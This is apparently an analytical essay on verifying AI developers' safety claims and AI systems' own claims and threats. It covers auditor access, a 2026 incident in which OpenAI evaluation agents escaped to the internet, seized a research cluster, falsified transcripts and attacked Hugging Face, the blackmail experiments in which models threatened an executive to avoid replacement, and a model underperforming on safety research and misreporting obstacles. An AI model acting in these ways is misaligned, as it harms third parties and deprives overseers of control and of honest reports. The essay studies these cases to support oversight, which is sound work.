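A safety case gives the auditor definite premises to check. If a case depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If an auditor confirms six of them beyond doubt, the chance rises to 81%. At the second level, auditors would verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases, and at the third they would directly verify everything material.

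The developer still writes the case and decides which dangers it covers. Only the developer can check some of the premises, such as that it reported every bad result or that its monitors cover every training run.

Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case in June 2026 arguing that its internal cybersecurity tests were safe because the models couldn't reach the internet. According to OpenAI's later account, models in its training runs had been getting unintended internet access since 26 May. The argument would have been logical, but its main premise would have been false. An auditor could have discovered this only by reading the logs or interviewing the internal team that had noticed the access.

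### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had told law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anybody can download.

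OpenAI didn't know either, although the agents were its own. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate one of its own cybersecurity evaluations. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July.

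If an auditor had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its models had attacked another company, OpenAI would have honestly but wrongly said no. The four assurance levels differ mostly in how much deception by a developer they can withstand, but in this case the developer did not know about the attack. An audit of OpenAI's products might well also have missed the model that did most of the damage, because it was an internal one.

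In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It had first described the main model as "pre-release", but now said it was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected its statements about the length of the attack, the datasets, and the role of third parties.

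The biggest additions came in August. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI said that agents had been communicating without permission since May and had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. It published a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report. According to the report, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff had advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

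| What happened | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own investigation, which began before anyone knew whose agent it was |
| The attack came from OpenAI's systems | The hostname and outside account that Hugging Face found |
| Software that OpenAI used had unknown flaws | Its maker, JFrog, confirmed them |
| Hundreds of agents worked together | Outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, but OpenAI supplied both |
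| The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | None |
| Warning signs appeared from May onwards | None |
| Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster | None |
| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | None |

The first three facts have two sources, although the second sometimes confirms less than it seems to. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The notes confirm that the flaws existed, but not what the agents did with them. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later post-mortem, so Hugging Face's notice of 16 July is the more independent account. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

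Some of the claims that rest on OpenAI's word alone are more believable than others. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a missed warning or a takeover of its own cluster, so those admissions are credible. Its word is weaker evidence that customers' data was safe and that the main model wasn't a future product, because it would have wanted to say both whether or not they were true. The statement about the main model is also incomplete, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part in the attack with its usual safeguards reduced.

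### What six days inside OpenAI could establish

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

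The researchers also changed the explanation of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had said in July that they were trying to get the solutions to their test. Hugging Face's reconstruction reached the same conclusion, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and Fortune (2026) treated the reconstruction as confirmation of OpenAI's account. But Hugging Face had inferred the motive from the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

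The researchers had to work within limits that OpenAI set or agreed with them. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. It also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. The researchers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model.

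On their first two visits, the outside reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this larger set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the set for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to catch a developer that withholds transcripts, but it would fail if the developer had edited the messages to match.

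The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification. So even an auditor with a developer's complete logs may need to check whether the model has altered them.

There was also far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. The copies made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the copies had lied. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by accident. Commercial models had refused to process its records of the attack, so it analysed them with GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

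### Who gets access, and on whose terms

Outsiders' access had been improving before the incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave METR more non-public information and more editorial freedom than earlier evaluations had. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

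On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, as Amodei had. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

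METR has the highest of three tiers of access and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can meet. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged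 that OpenAI had chosen good partners and had plausibly met its promise to the White House, but not Altman's stronger one. That seems fair, because employees don't normally need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to.

Both companies chose their own evaluators, and a developer that also controls publication can hire several and publish only the most favorable result. Suppose an auditor would pass 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the developer does this with three such auditors, whose errors are independent, a dangerous system gets at least one pass 49% of the time and a safe one almost always does. A published pass is then only about twice as likely from a safe system, so the official learns much less from it, even though the auditors are as honest and competent as before. This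 is a good reason to discount praise from an evaluator that needs permission to publish.

### Secrets, delays and captured auditors

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. The worry is legitimate, but evaluators may most need to discuss the information that a company most wants to protect. For example, how OpenAI trained its main model was a trade secret, but was also relevant to whether other models would behave the same way. The best compromise so far is probably METR's right to say publicly that a redaction matters, without revealing what it covers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

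Testing a model outside the company can be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet while outside organisations, including the UK's AISI, were testing them under unusual conditions and with reduced safeguards. Giving unrestricted models to more evaluators creates more places where such accidents can happen. Having evaluators work inside the company reduces that risk but gives the developer more control over what they see.

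A second-level audit takes months, so a developer that had to finish one before each release would fall behind its competitors. Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this delay by starting while the developer is still training the model. They can also limit how often they study things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, and use automated checks for the rest. These methods help less when a model changes a great deal just before release. In that case, a narrow initial release would be safer than relying on an old audit.

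Others doubt that a handful of evaluators is enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He still prefers six evaluators to none. The six days at OpenAI produced more than a thousand pages of AI-written analysis, which supports his complaint about volume.

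The most serious objection is that auditors may go easy on the companies they depend on. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI while investigating the Hugging Face attack. But auditors also depend on companies for access, so a developer that can withdraw its invitation has influence even over an auditor it doesn't pay. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

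Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at the third level to get their funding from someone other than the company they audit. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. These measures would help most if a regulator also guaranteed access, so that a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by shutting the auditor out of the next audit.

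### Verification between hostile states

Two hostile states would each reject an auditor chosen by the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, even if one used all its resources to cheat.

To check a developer's claims, outsiders would first have to know where the AI chips are. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras straight away if both governments let them in. Future chips could instead report their own location, and servers around the world would check it by timing the chips' replies. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

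If the agreement banned large training runs, inspectors would then have to establish what the chips had been doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 aren't enough for a banned run that needs 5 million. But 20 such data centres would together have 6 million unverified chip-hours, which is enough, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

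To verify the hours, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though such a data centre would be hard to build. Another option is to limit the data flowing in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

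Finally, each state might want to test the other's models without either revealing its secrets. Secure hardware could prevent any code from running unless both had approved it, and could confirm that the tested model was the one in use. But today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government, and the tests could still miss dangers.

Most of these methods need years of development, but interviews and whistleblower programmes don't, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for a wide range of claims. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so states could verify many agreements soon if they wanted to badly enough. Rival states have accepted inspectors in weapons facilities before, but inspectors in an AI data centre would be close to the other side's most valuable commercial secrets as well as its military ones.

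## When the claim or threat comes from the AI system itself

Audits cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while asking a model what it can do costs almost nothing. A model may also make claims without being asked, for example that it holds stolen files and will publish them unless its operators leave it running.

### Predicting its own success

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, found that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. Anthropic also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

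Models have done worse at predicting their success on practical work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the problems they could solve.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, that paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for faulty code. They chose the contracts so that a model could fulfil about half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions and roughly broke even.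 In a third experiment, on longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Checking finished work doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had another copy of each model review its work.

| Model | Average chance of success, according to the reviewing copy | Actual success rate |
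|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing copies gave 72% of the failed work at least a 70% chance of being right. Even if they had been that confident about all the successful work, the likelihood ratio of a confident review would be 1/0.72, or about 1.4. The models succeeded 28% of the time on average, so a confident review could raise the probability of success to 35% at most. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed work they were confident about to 45%, which raises the maximum to 46%.

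Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that every model it tested overestimated its success at command-line tasks by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the smallest models were generally the furthest off. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Building a weapon or taking over a well-defended network is hard, so a model's claim that it could do either is probably less reliable than a claim that it can sort a list.

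A model's confidence can still help predict what it will attempt. In the contract experiment, models mostly accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above a consistent threshold. A model's claim that it could break into a network may therefore be better evidence that it would try than that it would succeed. Overconfidence also makes some sandbagging easier to catch. A model that aims for a particular low score needs an accurate estimate of which questions it can answer, and Barkan and colleagues expect an overconfident model to fall noticeably short of its target.

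### Describing its own conduct

Models are even worse at describing how they behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine tests on models from six developers. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own behaviour in various situations, then calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

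| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| How other models behaved, without asking the model anything | 0.53 |

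The models' answers seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how each model differs from the others. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were also 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. On average, an official would learn more about how a new model behaves from its competitors' test results than from asking the model.

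Developers also rely on models to report honestly on their own work. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found in November 2026 that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use models to run tests. If a model can't open half the records it is supposed to check and doesn't mention this, its report may look as if it checked them all and found no problems.

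In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model reported obstacles in safety research that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched programming tasks. It met about 16% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were described as capabilities research, but only about 10% when they were described as safety research. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and thought it might have found the tasks dubious and avoided openly refusing. Whatever the cause, the model's claim that it couldn't do a task was not good evidence that it lacked the ability.

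### Why training weakens a self-report, and when one is useful

People wrote most of a language model's training text before the model existed, and developers then reward the answers they prefer. Neither stage ensures that the model outputs "I can do this" only when it can. A model rewarded for modesty may deny abilities it has, and a model whose training text is full of stories about scheming machines may describe a scheme that it has no means or tendency to carry out. If training would produce the same statement whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement gives the official no evidence about whether it is true.

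Researchers disagree about how much access models have to their own internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained to predict that behaviour. But in a study of judgements about language, a model's apparent advantage in describing itself came largely from similarities between models. The paper concludes that accurate answers alone often can't show that a model is introspecting.

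Developers can train models to predict their own performance better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to estimate their accuracy on factual questions. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. Afterwards, an estimate read from their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. However, on subjects far from the training questions, the estimate depended mostly on how consistently a model gave the same answer, so a model that reliably chose the same wrong answer got a high estimate. This is a serious limitation for claims about catastrophic abilities, because developers don't have thousands of examples of catastrophes to train on.

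A self-report is more useful if someone can check it. If a model reports copying a password to a certain file, an engineer can open the file. An admission can also be informative when training discourages admissions. Suppose a model admits to 20% of its real violations and also admits to a violation in 1% of the cases where it did nothing wrong. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20, while a denial has a ratio of 0.8/0.99, or about 0.8, and barely changes the odds of a violation. These rates would differ if the questioner pressed the model to confess.

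### What makes a threat credible

A threat combines a claim about ability with a claim about intention. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling focused mainly on intention. Carrying out a threat often hurts the one who made it, so the target may reasonably doubt that they will follow through. Strikers, for example, lose their wages. Schelling's answer was *commitment*, or giving up the freedom to back down. A negotiator might stake their reputation on the threat or hand the decision to someone who won't compromise. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he added that the target must also believe that complying will prevent the harm.

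The political scientist James Fearon also dealt with ability in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them. Revealing the truth isn't always an option, because an opponent who learns about a secret weapon can prepare for it.

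An AI system that threatens to disable a hospital's computers has the same difficulty proving that it can. If it identifies the flaw it would use, the hospital can repair the flaw, and if it doesn't, the hospital has only the system's word. But Fearon's argument assumes that each side knows its own strength, and models' estimates of their own abilities are often wrong. A model that overestimates its abilities could make an empty threat without lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch every empty threat.

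A system that threatens to retaliate if its operators shut it down can't carry out the threat after the shutdown unless it has already arranged a way to do so, such as a scheduled message, a copy on another machine or a human accomplice. Operators can look for such arrangements, though they may not find them all.

### The blackmail experiments

The best-known threats by AI models come from *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Each of 16 models played Alex, an agent that managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails saying that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a model that had opposing goals. Other emails showed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

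Anthropic did not instruct Alex to blackmail anyone, but it wrote the emails to imply that other approaches would fail. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic ran each model 100 times, then tried a version in which Alex had no assigned goal and the new model had the same priorities.

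| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

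Kyle could have judged fairly easily whether Alex could carry out the threat. The message referred to a real secret, and he could confirm that Alex had access to the company's email. He could also have removed that access before replacing the model, which would have been better than giving in.

An obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic concedes much of this. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and forced the models to choose between failing and causing harm. They also placed the information about the affair next to the shutdown plan, so a model might have inferred that it was supposed to use the affair. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on scheming more broadly, comparing it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that scheming studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions,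 and that worried researchers may read too much into what they see.

The control condition in Anthropic's study suggests that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict, and not merely to a compromising secret. Most of the other companies' models also resorted to blackmail, although Anthropic hadn't tuned the prompts to them. Anthropic also replied that a more realistic test might produce even more blackmail. In 500 runs, it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

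That reply is weaker than it looks. Anthropic didn't choose which runs the model would regard as real, so whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also acknowledges that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The experiments show that many models could threaten blackmail without being asked to. The 96% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

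Later work found that the rates depend heavily on the instructions. *From 8B to frontier*, a LessWrong post, describes a replication with 22 models and about 7,000 responses. More permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%.

By June 2026, the published scenario no longer led some models to blackmail the executive. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that models refused, apart from some replies that were cut off partway through a refusal, and concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. In May, Anthropic had reported in *Teaching Claude why* that training a model on prompts very like the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well,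 carried over better. A low score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't make threats elsewhere.

Other kinds of misconduct still occur. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

### How often a threat is real

Kyle could check what Alex was able to do, but the target of a threat often can't. Suppose 1,000 AI systems could threaten their operators with a serious cyberattack, but only 50, or 5%, could carry it out. All 50 make the threat, and so do half of the other 950. The operators receive 525 threats, and 50 of them, or about 10%, are real.

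Suppose the operators ask for a demonstration that every capable system can give but that only one bluffer in twenty can fake. About 24 of the 475 bluffers pass, along with all 50 capable systems. A threat from a system that passes is real about 68% of the time.

A capable system may refuse to give a demonstration because it would reveal how to stop the system. If only half of the capable systems agree, the results are less clear.

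| What the operators observe | Threat is real if all capable systems agree | Threat is real if half of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| The threat alone | 10% | 10% |
| The threat and a successful demonstration | 68% | 51% |
| The threat but no successful demonstration | 0% | 5% |

When the possible harm is large, the probability that a threat is real may still be too high to ignore after the system fails or refuses to demonstrate the capability. Operators can take the threat seriously without giving in to it. They can cut the system's network access, change passwords and look for copies. All of these steps would be sensible if the threat had a 10% chance of being real, and most would do little harm if it were a bluff.

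### Why giving in invites more threats

In the example, half of the incapable systems bluff, but that share depends on how often bluffing works. Suppose a successful bluff gains 100 units for the system's assigned goal, or for a person directing it, and a failed one loses 20 because the operators restrict the system. Bluffing then produces a gain on average if the operators give in more than one time in six. If they give in half the time, all 950 incapable systems have a reason to bluff, and if they all do, only 5% of threats are real. If the operators give in one time in ten, bluffing loses 8 units on average.

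Conceding to an AI system could also have wider effects than conceding to one person. The same model may run as thousands of copies, and later models may learn from published accounts of what worked. If training rewards finishing a task, and a threat removes an obstacle to finishing it, training may make threats more common even if the model never estimates their chance of success.

However, a reputation for refusing makes refusing more dangerous over time, because bluffers drop out and a larger share of the remaining threats are real. Operators may also doubt that today's models respond to such incentives. In the blackmail experiments, a line of instructions changed the blackmail rates a great deal, and a firm policy may not deter a model that isn't weighing gains against losses. The policy would still discourage people who use models to make threats for them.

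### Claims that carry their own proof

Some claims are easy to check even if nobody trusts the claimant, and mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms, whatever the model's motives. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the model's claim and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption.

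An official can check several other claims by setting a problem that is hard to solve but easy to mark.

| Claim | A check that doesn't rely on trust | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I have proved this theorem" | Run the proof through a checker | How much help the system had |
| "I can factor very large numbers" | Multiply two secret prime numbers, give the system the result, and ask for the primes | Whether it can factor larger ones |
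| "I hold your private key" | Ask it to sign a new random message, and check the signature with the public key | Who else has the key |
| "I can read files on this server" | Put a random code in a protected file and ask for the code | Whether it can change or delete files |

The private-key test avoids the difficulty that Fearon described, because the system can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. Cryptographers have extended this idea in *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, the checker sets a series of random challenges, and someone without the secret has a 50% chance of passing each one, or a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. In the earlier example, we would expect fewer than one of the 475 bluffers to pass all ten. If all 50 capable systems passed, about 99% of the threats from systems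 that passed would be real.

All these checks apply to something that already exists, such as a proof or a key, so they can't verify an intention, which concerns what the system will do later in circumstances nobody can list in advance. A signature on the message "I will publish the files at noon" proves who holds the key, but not whether the sender will publish the files. Access to the model's weights wouldn't be enough either, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, as Ministral 8B did.

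A system can make its intention easier to check by building a mechanism to carry it out. It might show its operators a program that will publish the files at noon unless someone enters a password. This is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and an engineer can read the code to see whether it would work. The system's promise to keep the files private if the operators comply is much harder to check, because it can prove that it has a file but not that it has deleted every copy.

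### The danger of asking for a demonstration

A demonstration may itself do the harm, as when a system proves it can shut down a power station by shutting one down. Even a limited demonstration may require giving the system network access or passwords, or weakening its safeguards, which may enable it to carry out a threat it couldn't before. A test environment may not contain the system, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A successful demonstration can also show other attackers what to do.

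Operators can reduce these risks by choosing the test themselves. If a system says it can take over a hospital's network, they can build an isolated copy with no patient data, hide a random code on it, and ask the system to retrieve the code. They shouldn't give the system any new access for the test. If it succeeds, they have good evidence of the ability without risking patients. If it fails, the copy may have lacked a weakness that the real network has, so they should still change the passwords.

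## What each mistake costs, and what waiting buys

Testing a claim takes time, and a real danger may cause harm before the result arrives. An official who receives a warning can act at once, test first, or restrict the system while the test runs. We can compare these responses by extending the earlier example of a developer's warning.

### Whether to test first

In that example, a warning raised the probability of danger to about 14%, because 45 of the developer's 330 warnings were about dangerous models. A missed danger causes a loss of 10 units, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1.

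If the official acts on all 330 warnings, the 285 false alarms cause a loss of 285 units, or 0.86 per warning. If the official ignores them all, the loss is 450 units, or 1.36 per warning.

Now suppose the official can order a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and acts only on flagged models. The test catches 36 of the 45 dangerous models and misses 9, for a loss of 90 units. It also flags an average of 28.5 harmless models, for a loss of another 28.5 units. The total loss is 118.5 units, or 0.36 per warning, which is 0.50 less than the loss from acting at once. The test is therefore worth ordering if running it adds no more than 0.50 units of loss per warning.

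A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Here a flag raises the probability of danger to 56%, above the 9% action threshold, and a clean result lowers it to about 3%, below the threshold. If the test detected fewer than about 43% of real dangers, the probability would stay above 9% even after a clean result, and the official would act either way.

So far this assumes that no danger strikes before the result. Let *s* be the chance that a real one does. Early strikes add to the cost only for the 36 dangerous models that the test would have caught, because the official would have missed the other 9 anyway. Each early strike costs 10 units, so the total cost of testing first becomes:

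**118.5 + 360*s***

The cost of testing reaches 285, the cost of acting at once, when *s*, the chance that a real danger strikes before the result, is about 46%. Above that, acting at once has the lower cost.

The official could also restrict the model temporarily while the test runs. Suppose the restriction prevents all harm while it lasts but causes a loss of 0.2 units if the model is harmless. Restricting 285 harmless models adds 57 units to the original 118.5, for a total of 175.5, or 0.53 per warning. This is less than the loss from unrestricted testing when 360*s* is more than 57, that is, when *s* is above about 16%.

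| Cost per warning, by chance that a real danger strikes before the result | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Test without a restriction | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Restrict, then test | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Acting at once never has the lowest cost in this table, but it would if the restriction cost enough. With these figures, restricting first stops being worthwhile above a cost of about 0.58 units per harmless model. A restriction that takes a widely used model offline, as the US order of June 2026 did, might well cost that much. If every real danger were certain to strike early, the restriction would also have to stop about 70% of the harm to be better than acting at once.

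The calculation also assumes that the official lifts the restriction after a clean result. That may be hard, because an official who lifts a restriction too soon is easier to blame than one who leaves it in place too long.

### Keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar choice about whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the wilderness. Its owner can develop it later but can't undo the development. If the owner expects to learn more, preserving the land is worth more than a calculation that ignores learning would suggest, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

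Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose a developer thinks publication has an 80% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing now gains 2 units on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of study would reveal whether the model is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 9 units. A developer that waits and publishes only a harmless model gains 7.2 units on average. If it waited and learned nothing, publishing would gain only 1.2. The difference of 6 units is the option value, and it comes entirely from what the developer learns.

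Option value favours whichever choice can be undone. People usually cite it as an argument for precaution, as Sunstein did, but the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. An order to delete a model, or a ban so long that the team behind it breaks up, may be as hard to reverse as publishing the weights, so option value is then a reason to delay the order or the ban. A short suspension that leaves the model intact keeps both options open.

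Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If nobody runs a test during a pause, the pause may still prevent harm, but the official will face the same decision when it ends. Sometimes people learn more from a limited release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### When nobody agrees on a probability

The official in the example had a probability to work with. *Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing without one. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The rule is to find each option's largest regret across all possible situations, then pick the option for which it is smallest.

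| Response | Regret if the model is harmless | Regret if a danger strikes after the result | Regret if a danger strikes before the result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test without a restriction | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict, then test | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

(The figures for testing are averages that allow for the test's mistakes.)

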